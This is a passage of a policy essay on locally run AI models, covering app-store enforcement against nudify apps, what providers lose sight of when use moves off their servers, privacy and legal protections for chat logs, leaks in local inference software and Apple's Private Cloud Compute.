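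### The test case: apps that make fake nudes

The best evidence on how well stores enforce such rules comes from "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude or a sexual video. Both companies ban these apps, yet the Tech Transparency Project found 47 of them on Apple's store in January 2026 (Rechsteiner, 2026, *Apple verschärft App-Store-Regeln gegen Nudify-Apps und KI-Deepfakes*). In April, a second investigation found that Apple's search suggestions and advertisements were leading people to such apps (Mendes, 2026, *Apple’s new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*).

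In July, San Francisco sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps that make nude images of people, Tate (2026) reports in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. The city relied on California laws against knowingly helping to create such images and gave the companies 28 days to respond, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). Apple said it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

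Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids* (2026) reports an October test in which investigators set up two Apple and two Google accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy. They turned on parental controls for one account of each type. They then searched for 14 terms and tried the first 15 apps from each search, using AI-generated photos of fictional women. Apple blocked five of the search terms and Google four, including "nudify" and "undress". Terms such as "face swap" still worked, and the accounts could reach 135 apps that made fake nudes or sexual videos.

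Parental controls made little difference because both stores base age ratings on what developers report about their own apps. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads in total, but that figure greatly overstates the abuse because it includes everyone who wanted an ordinary photo editor. Apps that the stores removed during the investigation kept working on the test phones, which is a more significant result for local AI.

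Apple published its stricter rules three days after the investigators asked it for comment. About two weeks later, WIRED described a network of more than 400 apps and websites posing as language tutors or fitness coaches. According to the excerpts in Tsai (2026), *Nudification Guidelines and Terminating Developer Accounts*, each newly installed app contacted a server that decided whether the user saw the innocent version or the explicit one, so an Apple reviewer could easily have seen only the innocent version. The network had been publishing apps for around a year, at times dozens a week, so it could replace apps faster than the stores took them down.

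AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026) reports that Apple removed 19 apps after that investigation. The 400 in the network included websites and Android apps, so the 19 removals don't show how many Apple missed. Still, Apple had banned hidden features well before October, and it was outsiders who found the network. Tsai, who develops Mac software, concludes that app review can punish this kind of deception only after it happens.

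Apple says it blocked more than 150,000 apps with security problems last year and closed over 193,000 developer accounts for fraud and abuse. Like the AI companies' threat reports, these totals don't show how much got through.

The nudify apps in the network WIRED reported on sent photos to a web service, so they tested the stores' enforcement, but not against AI that runs on the device. An app that contained its own model would be easier to catch in one respect, because reviewers would receive the model with the app, whereas a hosted app can add an ability from its server after review. It would be harder to stop once the store had removed it. Shutting down the server disables a hosted nudify app, but an installed app with its own model could run for as long as the phone does, unless the operating system's maker disables it remotely.

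### Ways around the store

A laptop owner can avoid app stores completely. Windows, macOS and Linux all run programs from any source, although Windows and macOS warn users about software from unrecognised developers. A network engineer or an intruder who wants a model to look for security holes can install Ollama in a few minutes.

Apple or Microsoft could treat Ollama, a program for running AI models locally, as malware, but the program itself is harmless and every legitimate user would be blocked too. They could instead scan for the files of particular dangerous models. A scanner that matches digital fingerprints would miss a model after almost any change to its weights, including the compression people routinely use to fit a model on a laptop. To catch altered copies, the scanner would have to recognise the model by its behaviour, which means testing files on people's computers.

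Web browsers offer another route, on phones as well as laptops. A web page can download a small model and run it on the device's graphics chip, with no app to review. Apple requires most iPhone browsers to use its engine, so it could restrict this for all web pages at once, but it does not approve individual websites. It recommends the web to developers whose apps do not suit its store. WIRED's network already depended on a web interface and could have offered the same page without an app.

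Developers can also distribute iPhone apps through other stores in the EU and Japan, and from their own websites in the EU. Apple still checks these apps, but against a shorter list of rules. In its April 2026 guidelines, that list included the ban on hidden features but not the one on pornography. A nudify app that was open about its purpose might therefore have passed the check, although it could still have been illegal. The October revision extended the list to cover apps that assist human trafficking or child exploitation. Vránová's account mentions no such extension for fake nudes of adults.

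Anyone with a Mac can also use Xcode, Apple's programming tool, to put an app on their own iPhone for free. That takes some skill, though an AI model can now supply much of it.

### The competition objection

Apple and Google decide which AI apps reach phones while promoting their own AI, so policing AI more gives them more chances to hinder competitors. MacRumors suspects that Apple aimed its October rules partly at Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which Apple reportedly threatened to remove from the store in April. Apple may have had a good safety reason, but an outsider would struggle to tell it from a commercial one.

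The EU's Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since 2024, was written to weaken this kind of control. It requires Apple to allow other app stores and lets it restrict them only through measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate to protect the device and its operating system. An AI model that generates fake nudes or phishing emails does not damage the phone, so Apple has little ground under this exception to refuse an app because of its model's outputs. A plan that relied on Apple to police all AI on European iPhones would therefore conflict with the Act.

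Android's new checks have drawn a similar complaint. Keep Android Open, a campaign against them, quotes F-Droid, a store for open-source apps, as calling them an "existential threat". The campaign also says there will be no opt-out, but users will be able to install apps from unverified developers after a 24-hour wait. Still, many volunteers who publish small apps may not want to give Google their identity documents, and few users will wait a day to install one of those apps.

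The objection is strong against broad discretion but weaker against narrow rules. Apple's two lists suggest a workable division, in which a short list covering deception and clearly illegal apps applies wherever an app comes from and each store sets its own standards of taste. For that to be fair, a company would have to apply the short list to its own AI and explain its decisions. Phillip Shoemaker, who used to run Apple's app review, describes a termination letter sent to the maker of an AI photo app. It named no app, date or screenshot, so the developer could not tell what to fix or dispute.

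### The danger of two censors

A government that wants to suppress an app needs to persuade only two companies. In September 2021, as Russians began voting in a parliamentary election, Apple and Google removed a tactical-voting app run by allies of the jailed opposition leader Alexei Navalny, after the authorities had threatened the companies' staff in Russia. A government could as easily demand that they remove an AI app that answers questions about a massacre the government denies. With Google's register of developers, it could also demand the developers' names.

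San Francisco's letters were also government pressure, but they cited a published law and named particular apps, and the companies could have challenged them in court. Requiring every government request to meet those conditions, and publishing the requests, would expose the worst abuses in countries with independent courts. It would not help much where a government can pass any law it likes. There, the best protection is people's ability to install software from outside the app stores, though this also limits how well the stores can control dangerous AI. Blocking unapproved programs on desktops would give such governments a powerful new tool for little gain in safety, because a determined attacker could switch to Linux.

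### Casual and determined users

App store controls mostly don't cover the most dangerous uses of AI. A phone has only a few gigabytes of memory available for a model, and the open-weight models that write working exploits run on workstations and servers, where neither company's store is involved. Stricter App Store rules would therefore affect neither an intruder nor an engineer using those models.

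Fake nudes are different because many of the people who make them are not determined. A teenager who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up if an app store search returns nothing and the alternative is to set up an image model on a computer. The stores could do much more to deter these users. A small watchdog group used four accounts and a list of search terms to find 135 apps, and Apple and Google could run the same test every week.

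App stores have the most power over people who sell harmful AI. The network WIRED reported on found customers through advertisements on Meta's platforms and took payments through Apple's and Google's systems, so a ban from those services could ruin the business even if its apps kept working on some phones. But someone who gives away a model for others to run at home doesn't need advertisements or payments.

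## What does society stop seeing when AI use leaves company servers?

When someone runs a model at home, nobody else has a record of their requests. Providers of hosted models keep records of requests, at least for a while, and use them to publish statistics on how people use AI and to catch misuse early. Police and courts can also ask for these records after something has gone wrong.

### What the companies learn

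Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how Anthropic finds patterns in conversations without having staff read them. The software, also called Clio, works in steps:

1. A Claude model writes a short description of each conversation, such as its topic, leaving out private details. The network engineer's request might become "find security flaws in a program".
2. The software turns each description into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and groups descriptions whose numbers are close together.
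3. It discards any group that comes from too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model writes a title and summary for each remaining group, and a further check removes any that still contain private information.
5. The software sorts the groups into broader categories, so an analyst can start with "writing" and work down to something as narrow as dark comedy.

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they already knew. It identified the right category with 94% accuracy, against 5% for random guessing. In a check of 5,000 real conversations, they found no group that revealed private information. That check covered ordinary use, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studied how someone might extract private information from summaries like Clio's. Clio costs about $49 per 100,000 conversations.

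Anthropic publishes broader results in its Economic Index. For the March 2026 edition, it sampled a single week in February, about a million conversations according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*. For the June edition, it sampled conversations every day (Anthropic, 2026). Personal use rose from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On 14 April, the day before the US tax deadline, questions about tax were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Conversations most often produced explanations (17%), documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%).

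OpenAI began with a one-off study, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), which used software to classify a sample of conversations. Practical guidance, seeking information and writing made up nearly 80% of them. OpenAI now publishes such figures regularly. *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (Rijo, 2026) examines all 24 files of the October release, which cover a million requests a month from adults with individual accounts. An AI model sorts the requests into categories.

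| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, on any topic | 51.6% | 32.2% |

The fall in programming does not show that people want less help with code. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) leaves out business accounts and the company's coding agent, Codex, and warns that its figures probably understate business and technical use. A programmer's switch from ChatGPT to Codex would therefore look like a drop in demand, though OpenAI could still look up the Codex use. A switch to a model on a laptop would look the same, and nobody could look up how much the programmer used it.

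### Was it ever a public view?

Companies choose what to publish from these records, so the public may not have seen much to begin with. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition discourages providers from releasing usage data, because rivals could use it to learn about the providers' customers. They left business customers out of their published results. OpenAI excludes people who have deleted their accounts or refused to let it train on their data, who are probably more concerned about privacy than most users. Anthropic's June report gives no total number of conversations, so readers cannot tell whether a category with a falling share is shrinking or just growing more slowly than the others.

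Outsiders cannot check much of this. *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, by Chatterji and colleagues, lets anyone download and reuse its figures, but these are percentages by category, so a researcher who thinks the categories are badly drawn cannot re-sort the original messages.

The objection is strong for statistics but weaker for misuse, because a company that spots an attack can close accounts and warn victims without publishing anything. Governments could also require more openness, for example through a law obliging OpenAI to let independent researchers run their own classifiers on its messages. Doing the same for conversations that exist only on laptops would require monitoring people's computers.

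### How much use has moved?

Nobody counts requests to local models. The most visible figure is downloads, such as GLM-5.3's total of about 410,000 in a month, but downloads are a poor guide to use. One copy may sit unused on a hobbyist's drive while another serves a company with thousands of staff. A server that downloads the files again each time it starts adds many downloads for one user, and copies shared over an internal network add none.

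A scan by two security firms, reported in SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, shows that storing a model is only loosely related to using it. Computers on home and telecom networks held more models on average than other machines but were less likely to be running one when scanned.

The scan looked for Ollama, which by default accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. The owner can open it to the internet by changing one setting, and scanners can then find it. Over 293 days, SentinelLABS and Censys found 175,108 exposed servers in 130 countries. More than a third appeared only once, and about 23,000 persistent ones accounted for most of the activity.

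Much of the 22-fold increase in exposed servers reported by *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*, a newsletter article, is probably an effect of how people counted. The article compares 1,139 servers in September 2025 with over 25,000 in April 2026, using the same search engine. It argues that the search engine's improved recognition of Ollama cannot explain an increase that large. However, Censys' *Ollama Drama* counted about 10,600 around the time of the earlier search, even after removing suspected honeypots, which are decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, found 32,723 exposed servers on 4 July 2026, about three times Censys' figure, though the two counts may treat decoys differently.

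These scans miss every Ollama server whose owner left the setting alone, and nobody knows what share that is. Suppose one server in a hundred is exposed, and each handles 20 requests a day:

32,723 × 100 × 20 ≈ 65 million requests a day

ChatGPT alone was receiving more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to UNU's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. On the assumptions above, local use would equal less than 3% of that volume. If only one server in a thousand were exposed to the internet, local use would equal about a quarter, but that would mean 33 million computers were running Ollama, which seems too many. Local use is probably a few percent of the total, with a wide margin of error. Private clusters could add a lot, since their owners have good reason to keep them off the internet and a single automated agent can send thousands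 of requests a day.

The models on exposed servers are also mostly small. SentinelLABS found that the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, a tiny fraction of GLM-5.3's size.

Providers lose sight of AI use faster than local use grows, because open-weight models also run on other companies' servers. When someone uses GLM-5.3 through Fireworks, for example, Z.ai does not see the conversation and Fireworks normally does not keep it.

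### Why statistics survive a small exodus

Suppose a share *m* of all AI use has moved to local models. The resulting error in any published percentage is:

error = *m* × (share among hosted users − share among local users)

The difference in brackets cannot exceed 100 percentage points, so the error cannot exceed *m*. If 3% of use has moved, OpenAI's figure of 21.4% for writing is within 3 points of the figure for everyone. OpenAI also left out Codex, which may well distort its programming figure by more than that.

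Providers can lose much of their early warning of misuse even if few users leave, because the people with the most to hide have the most reason to go. For example, a provider might have a million users, of whom 100 run scams. If 30,000 users switch to local models, including 60 of the scammers, the provider's usage statistics barely change, but it can no longer see most of the scammers.

Society would also lose the ability to connect accounts. For safety work, Anthropic runs Clio without the minimum group size or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. In one case, Clio grouped many accounts that were asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but they were part of a spam network, which Anthropic removed. If the same people had run models on 50 laptops, nobody could have linked their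 requests.

Developers learn from this monitoring too. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, then ran Clio to look for harms it had not predicted. It also found that its filters wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs and questions about the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters, and often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Z.ai can study how customers use GLM-5.3 on its own servers, but not how people use the copies they have downloaded.

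Tamkin and colleagues say Clio is not useful for finding rare behaviour, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Providers rely on filters and human reviewers for those cases. Local use removes that chance of detection, and nobody knows how large it is.

### Evidence after harm

A provider's records tie requests to an account, which can help investigators identify the person behind an act. They can also show what a company knew, as OpenAI's did after the Tumbler Ridge attack.

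In a lawsuit, company records can show what a user asked and what the model answered, and courts can stop companies from deleting them. In May 2025, a US judge in The New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted.

Running a model locally still leaves some evidence. Ibrahim and colleagues planted unique codes in prompts to local models and recovered them from the computer's memory after the model had answered. They also found that popular programs for running models can save prompts on the drive as plain text. Police who seize a suspect's laptop may learn a lot, but they need a suspect first, and an owner who expects a search can delete the files or destroy the drive.

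Exposed servers can also mislead investigators. Strangers can send requests to them for free, so an attack that seems to come from a family's home computer may be the work of someone on another continent. SentinelLABS could not classify the networks behind 16% to 19% of the servers it saw, depending on the method, and the owners of those servers would be hard to find.

Copyright enforcement can depend on intermediary companies. The EU's 2019 Copyright Directive, for example, relies on large platforms to block infringing uploads. Moody (2026) argues in *How The Spread Of Local AI Models Makes Copyright Enforcement Harder* that this approach no longer fits a world where people generate images and text on their own machines. Someone who makes pictures of a famous cartoon character on a laptop uploads nothing, so no platform can block them, and no provider has a prompt that would prove their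 intent.

Moody is a long-standing critic of copyright law and treats this as further proof that the Directive is out of date. A rightsholder would call it a partial loss, since they can still find pictures that the person sells or posts on a large site and demand their removal. Moody also quotes a legal blog that suggests local users avoid having their data passed to rightsholders under Article 53 of the EU's AI Act. That article requires developers to have a copyright policy but does not give rightsholders users' conversations, so local use takes little away from them on this point. According to the same blog, the sites where people share adapted models now need attention, and those sites do keep records.

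### What could replace the missing records?

Researchers can use surveys to ask about local use directly and to learn things that chat logs leave out. In Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), for example, people at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. However, Anthropic found those companies because they were its customers, and nobody has a customer list for downloaded models.

Surveys also reach some users more easily than others. Anthropic linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to their actual use. Only 12% of these users were women, and roughly 30% worked in computing or mathematics, against 4% of American workers. A survey of firms would have to ask how much work they give to local models, because a firm that tried one once and a firm that runs its call centre on one would both say yes if asked whether they had used one. It would miss staff who use a model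 without telling anyone, and few people will admit to fraud in any survey.

Some people will share their conversations voluntarily. MFour, a market research company, began collecting ChatGPT conversations from a consumer panel in November 2025 and had more than two million within a few months. A similar panel could record conversations with local models, but volunteers are not typical users. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude's users with two public collections of chatbot conversations and found that coding was common in all three, at 15% to 25%, but that they otherwise differed a lot. One collection was full of requests for image-generation prompts, and the other had many users testing what the model would refuse. Panels could produce decent statistics on ordinary use if someone corrected for who joins, but they would give almost no warning of misuse.

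Incident reports start from the harm, so they do not depend on the user's cooperation, but victims rarely know what tools an attacker used. A hospital can report a ransomware attack within hours without knowing whether the gang used a local model, a hosted one or no AI at all. Investigators may find out only if police seize the gang's computers, which can take years.

Researchers can also look for harmful output in public, as the Tech Transparency Project did with nudify apps. They can learn this way how much harm reaches the public, but seldom which model produced it. The method works for fake nudes, scam websites and spam, because the people behind them need an audience or customers. It would miss an intruder who used GLM-5.3 to break into one company and kept quiet about it.

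## What is the privacy and civil-liberties case for running AI locally?

The records that help providers and police also document people's private lives. Supporters of local AI argue that stored conversations leak, that identity checks end anonymous use, that a company or government can cut off people's access, and that activists under authoritarian rule need tools nobody can monitor.

### Conversations that get out

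People tell chatbots things they would tell few other people. In January 2026, a security researcher found that an exposure at Chat & Ask AI, an app that claims more than 50 million users, made 300 million messages from more than 25 million people readable, according to *Millions of peoples' privacy rights reportedly compromised in AI apps data breach* (Maiberg, 2026). Some had asked the app about suicide, according to 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*. *Thousands of private user conversations with Elon Musk's Grok AI chatbot* (Nolan, 2025) reported that by August 2025 search engines had indexed more than 370,000 Grok conversations, including medical and psychological questions.

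Conversations also reach outsiders without any break-in. Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, examined the websites of 42 chatbots, including some for health, legal or educational questions. They modified a browser to trace each piece of outgoing data to the user action that triggered it. Twenty-one sites sent conversation titles to outside trackers, and nine sent users' prompts word for word. Many also sent trackers the user's email address, which can link a conversation to a person.

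Users may have agreed to some of this. MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked a judge in August 2026 to dismiss a privacy suit, arguing that the user had accepted terms saying the company might disclose prompts to third parties.

Courts can also order the release of conversations that an AI company wants to keep secret. On 3 December 2026 a federal judge in California, Jacqueline Scott Corley, ordered the release of most of the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations, which OpenAI had fought to keep sealed (The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026)). The case for release was unusually strong, since the shooter was dead and the families wanted answers.

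Police have used chat records to find a suspect. In 2025, US investigators in a child exploitation case knew a suspect only by an online username. The suspect had told an undercover investigator about asking ChatGPT what would happen if Sherlock Holmes met Q from Star Trek. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), prosecutors obtained a warrant requiring OpenAI to identify whoever had typed that question.

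Running a model locally closes all these routes, because no company holds the conversation. It does not protect against a search of the device. In a vandalism case that the Congressional Research Service describes, the suspect gave police the passcode to a phone, where they found incriminating ChatGPT conversations.

### Anonymous use

A person who has shown a passport to an AI company may hesitate to ask about an illegal abortion or an employer's fraud. The EFF, an American digital-rights group, compares a chat thread to a handwritten diary and warns that without privacy protections people would hold back from using AI to learn, express themselves and seek help. It wants police to need a warrant for chat logs, which is a narrower demand than anonymity. A warrant requirement protects users only if companies and courts behave well, while a company that never learned a user's name has less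 to give away. People who hold back leave no trace, so they are hard to count.

Requiring payment can exclude people as well as identify them. Alex Gladstein, who trains activists to use AI with the Human Rights Foundation, argues in *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026) that hosted models generally require a card from a trusted bank, which shuts out billions of people. Free versions of the main chatbots weaken this argument, though they are less useful to someone who needs an AI agent to work for hours.

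Gladstein adds that nobody can stop a person from downloading a model from a site such as Hugging Face, but a government can block the site, or the site can ask for identification, as Tse and colleagues would like some sites to do. A person who wanted to stay anonymous would then have to get a copy from someone else.

### Being cut off

Anthropic's customers lost Claude Fable 5 for 18 days in June 2026 because of a government order unrelated to their conduct. Providers can also ban an innocent customer by mistake, retire a model or leave a country. This dependence on providers is one of the worries behind the open-weights letter from Nvidia, Microsoft and other companies (2026). It is separate from secrecy, since a newspaper willing to publish its prompts may still not want its production system to stop overnight.

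A downloaded model protects users from losing access, but it becomes outdated. Someone who has GLM-5.3 can keep using it but gets no successor if the developer stops publishing models. People with only a laptop are limited to models small enough to run on it. For many organisations, even those that use a hosted model every day, a smaller local model would be a cheap backup during a shutdown.

This benefit cannot be separated from the risk. A dissident and an extortionist both gain from a model that nobody can withdraw.

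### Activists under authoritarian rule

Gladstein's main example is a dissident, perhaps in Iran, India or Thailand, planning a protest the night before it happens. If she asks a hosted chatbot for help, the provider can read her plan, a government can request it, and a spy or a rogue employee can steal it. Gladstein says AI companies comply with some government requests in order to stay in business, and points to the companies' own transparency reports.

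The danger a provider adds depends on the user's country. An American company has little reason to answer requests from Iran's police, but more reason to answer those from a government where it has staff and customers. Data held by a provider can be stolen or leaked in any country.

The gains seem large for groups with few staff. The Human Rights Foundation has worked with dozens of campaigners over the past year, including Srdja Popovic of Serbia and Leopoldo López of Venezuela. Gladstein describes activists who built apps for the families of jailed dissidents, tools for organising protests more securely and ways to communicate when the internet goes down. He runs the training and has no comparison group, but it is plausible that AI helps campaigners who cannot afford a programmer by doing some of a programmer's work.

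Gladstein concedes that fully local AI is still at an early stage, because models small enough for a phone cannot run the agents that activists need. A capable laptop narrows that gap, but it costs more than many activists can afford, and police can seize it. Authoritarian governments can also download the same models, and have far more hardware to run them on. Gladstein answers that these governments already use AI for surveillance, so withholding it from their opponents would only worsen the imbalance.

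### How far American law protects chat logs

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, so police usually need a warrant based on probable cause. But under the "third-party doctrine", people lose that protection for information they voluntarily give to someone else. The Supreme Court applied the doctrine to bank records in 1976. Read broadly, it would leave everything typed into a hosted chatbot unprotected.

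The U.S. Supreme Court has since narrowed the doctrine. In 2018 it held that police had carried out a search when they obtained a week of a suspect's phone-location records. In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on 29 June 2026, police investigating a robbery had made Google hand over data on phones within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. The government argued that Okello Chatrie, whom police identified this way, had chosen to share the data and that two hours of it revealed little. Six of the nine justices concluded that obtaining it was a search.

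Justice Kagan's opinion compares location records to emails, documents and photographs, which people reasonably regard as their own even when Google stores them. A chat log is more like a document than location data is, so the reasoning should help chatbot users. But the Court did not decide whether it covers chat logs, and as of May the Congressional Research Service had found no federal ruling on the question. The Court also left open whether the warrant in Chatrie's case was valid.

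The Stored Communications Act may protect AI chat logs less than people expect. It limits when communication and cloud companies may disclose customers' messages, and sets out what legal order the government needs to obtain them. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Her ruling concerned evidence in a lawsuit, and another company might argue the point better. If other courts agreed with her, chat logs would lack a protection that emails have.

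The Fourth Amendment also restrains only the government, so it doesn't protect against leaks, trackers or a private opponent's demand for records in a lawsuit. Nor does it make conversations with a chatbot privileged. According to Best Lawyers, a federal judge in Manhattan ruled that attorney-client privilege did not cover a defendant's conversations with Claude. Running a model locally would not create the privilege, but Anthropic would have no copy of the conversations to hand over.

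A "reverse" warrant starts from data and works back to a suspect. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society (CIS, 2025) objects that these warrants are inherently too broad because they cover everyone who was in a place or searched for a phrase. The Sherlock Holmes warrant was narrow in practice, since probably only one person had typed that question, but a warrant for everyone who asked a chatbot how to remove a bloodstain would include many innocent people.

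The closest precedent for local AI is Google's handling of location data. Police sent Google 982 geofence warrants in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020. In July 2025 Google moved the records from its servers to users' own devices, and it says it can no longer answer such warrants. The move protected users a year before the Supreme Court ruled on geofence warrants. It also blocks valid warrants, including those that could help police identify a robber.

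### Are model weights speech?

Supporters of open weights also argue that the First Amendment's protection of free speech limits the government's power to stop people publishing them. The Abundance Institute, an American advocacy group, made this case to the Commerce Department in its *Public Interest Comment* (2024).

Their usual precedent is *Bernstein v. United States*. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get a licence to share it, so he sued. In 1999 a federal appeals panel ruled two to one that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional, because programmers use source code to express ideas to one another. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing. The opinion is still influential, but it isn't binding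 because it was withdrawn.

Encryption is a close parallel in some ways, because it also helped both criminals and dissidents and nobody could recall it once it was published. The weak point is the comparison between source code and weights. An article in Lawfare argues that people write source code partly for others to read, whereas weights work only as instructions to a machine. Researchers do study weights to learn how a model works, but few people publish or download them for that purpose.

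Another Lawfare article argues the opposite, that rules aimed at language models should have to pass strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test. Even some allies of that view think Bernstein is not enough. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer quoted in thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants lawyers to move beyond the slogan "code is speech" and look for cases showing that creating, distributing and using AI is protected expression.

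If courts did treat weights as speech, requiring a licence to publish them would be a prior restraint, which courts presume unconstitutional. The government would have to show something like an imminent threat to national security. It might be able to show that for a model that writes exploits, but probably not for one that writes poems. A right to publish would do little for a user who depends on Chinese weights if Beijing stopped their release.

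### The right to compute

Montana has protected users more directly with the Right to Compute Act, which its governor signed in April 2025. Under the Montana Legislature's *Right to compute* (2025), state restrictions on privately owning or using "computational resources for lawful purposes" must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. The James Madison Institute, a think tank that supports such laws, reads "computational resources" as covering hardware, software, machine learning and cryptography.

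The law puts the burden of proof on the government. A Montana rule that banned people from owning powerful graphics cards would probably fail, while one against using AI for fraud would survive, since fraud is not a lawful purpose. A state rule requiring identification to rent a server is harder to classify, because it makes using the server less private without forbidding it.

A state law cannot override federal export controls, so the act would not have prevented the June order. The act also restricts only governments, so Apple can still refuse an app and Anthropic can still close an account.

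### What victims are owed

Privacy for the user can harm other people. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people, six of them children. Survivors, families and the government of British Columbia are suing OpenAI, and the province opposed sealing the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. A main issue in the lawsuits is how ChatGPT replied when she said she was a minor with mental health problems. If she had used a model on a laptop, the families would have had no provider to hold responsible.

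A girl whose classmates make fake nudes of her and a pensioner who loses savings to a scam also have rights to privacy and safety, which are as real as the user's. A supporter of local AI can answer that most private use has no victim, and that nobody searches every home just because some contain evidence of crimes.

Monitoring can also be narrower than critics assume. OpenAI has previewed a system in which staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Judge Corley refused OpenAI's blanket request for secrecy but let the parties seal conversations about making weapons and explosives. A warrant can be limited to one account and one month.

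Such limits help an ordinary user in a country with independent courts much more than they help a dissident, because the company or government that sets a limit can later remove it. Even with limits, a filter looking for planned violence will sometimes flag a novelist. The case for narrow monitoring is therefore strong for the most capable hosted models, where the possible harm is great, and weaker for a small model that helps people write letters.

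### What local software keeps

Local use does not guarantee privacy even when nothing leaves the machine. For *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026), Ibrahim and colleagues looked for leaks in the loading of the model file, the computer's memory, the files that programs save, and the connection through which several people share one model. Their tests included planting codes in prompts.

Loading was the only area where they found no problem. Over 24 hours, they fed the software more than 12 million inputs, many of them malformed, and none crashed it or caused it to load a corrupted model.

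Memory did much worse, with 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt remaining after each answer. When 12 simulated users took turns on one running program, the researchers recovered prompts from 11 of them. Programs copy a prompt many times while preparing it for the model, and the computer does not wipe that memory when it frees it. Erasing some of the copies cut the recovered text by 69%, but the researchers could still recover prompts from the same 11 users. Using a graphics card for part of the work did not solve the problem. After closing the program, the researchers found nothing in the memory it had used, though they did not establish that the computer had physically erased it.

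The version of LM Studio tested saved prompts in a plain-text log by default, and the researchers could still read them days later. Changing one setting stopped the logging. They found no saved prompts from Ollama. They also monitored the network during 205 Ollama sessions and a similar LM Studio test, and saw neither program send prompts out.

Sharing a model caused the most serious failures. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, can save a conversation and reload it later. In all 200 trials, a user with a valid password could reload another user's saved conversation, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other user's secret. An outsider could also learn whether someone had recently sent a particular opening text, because the server answered faster when it had already processed that text.

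How serious these flaws are depends on the user. Someone alone with a laptop mainly needs to switch off logging, close the program after use and encrypt the drive. The leftover copies in memory are a danger if another program on the same account is malicious or if police seize the computer while the model is running. Such a seizure is the dissident's main danger. A clinic or law firm whose staff share one server has a bigger problem, because the flaw lets colleagues read each other's conversations. The tests covered particular versions and settings, so updates may fix some of these faults.

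### Remote processing that the operator cannot read

Apple offers a middle course for requests too demanding for a phone. It announced Private Cloud Compute in 2024, and designed it so that Apple itself cannot read what users send. It works roughly like this:

1. Each server's chip measures the software running on it and signs the result with a key built into the hardware.
2. Apple lists the measurement of every approved version in a public log, and publishes the software so that outside researchers can inspect it.
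3. The user's phone encrypts the request so that only servers running a listed version can open it.
4. A relay run by another company hides the phone's internet address from Apple.
5. The server answers and then deletes the request. It has no tool that lets staff log in and look.

The phone therefore gets good evidence that the server runs software Apple has made public. This gives users more assurance than a privacy policy, because researchers would have a chance to notice if Apple added a way to read requests. The evidence does not prove that the software is free of flaws or that nobody has tampered with the chips. The user also has to trust Apple, which makes the phone, the server and the key.

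| | Ordinary hosted model | Private remote processing | User's own hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company leak stored conversations? | Yes | By design it stores none | No |
| Can police or courts get conversations from the company? | Yes, while it keeps them | By design it has none to give | No |
| Can the company require identification? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can the company cut the user off? | Yes | Yes | No |
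| Can filters refuse a request? | Yes | Yes, inside the server | Only if the owner keeps them |
| Can staff investigate misuse later? | Yes | Only from alerts built into the software | No |

Private remote processing protects conversations well against leaks and can allow near-anonymous use if the operator chooses. Users can still lose access, because Apple can close the service, by choice or under orders. For an activist, it is safer than an ordinary chatbot as long as her government cannot force the company to withdraw it.

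Its effect on misuse monitoring is mixed. The operator can still run filters on the server, update them and replace the model. It could also let the server send out a bare alert, and researchers could check the published software to see exactly what the alert reveals. But staff could not read a flagged conversation to see whether a filter had made a mistake, and the operator would have nothing to show a court. If an intruder split an attack into hundreds of harmless-looking requests, a filter would check each one, but nobody would see that they belonged together unless the software linked them.

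## What can reduce harm when access can no longer be controlled?

An attacker with a capable model on their own machine still needs other things to do harm. Large jobs require many chips, a biological weapon requires physical material, a computer break-in requires an unpatched flaw, and a scam requires a victim who pays. Governments, companies and ordinary defenders can act on each of these without knowing which model the attacker runs.

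### Controls built into chips

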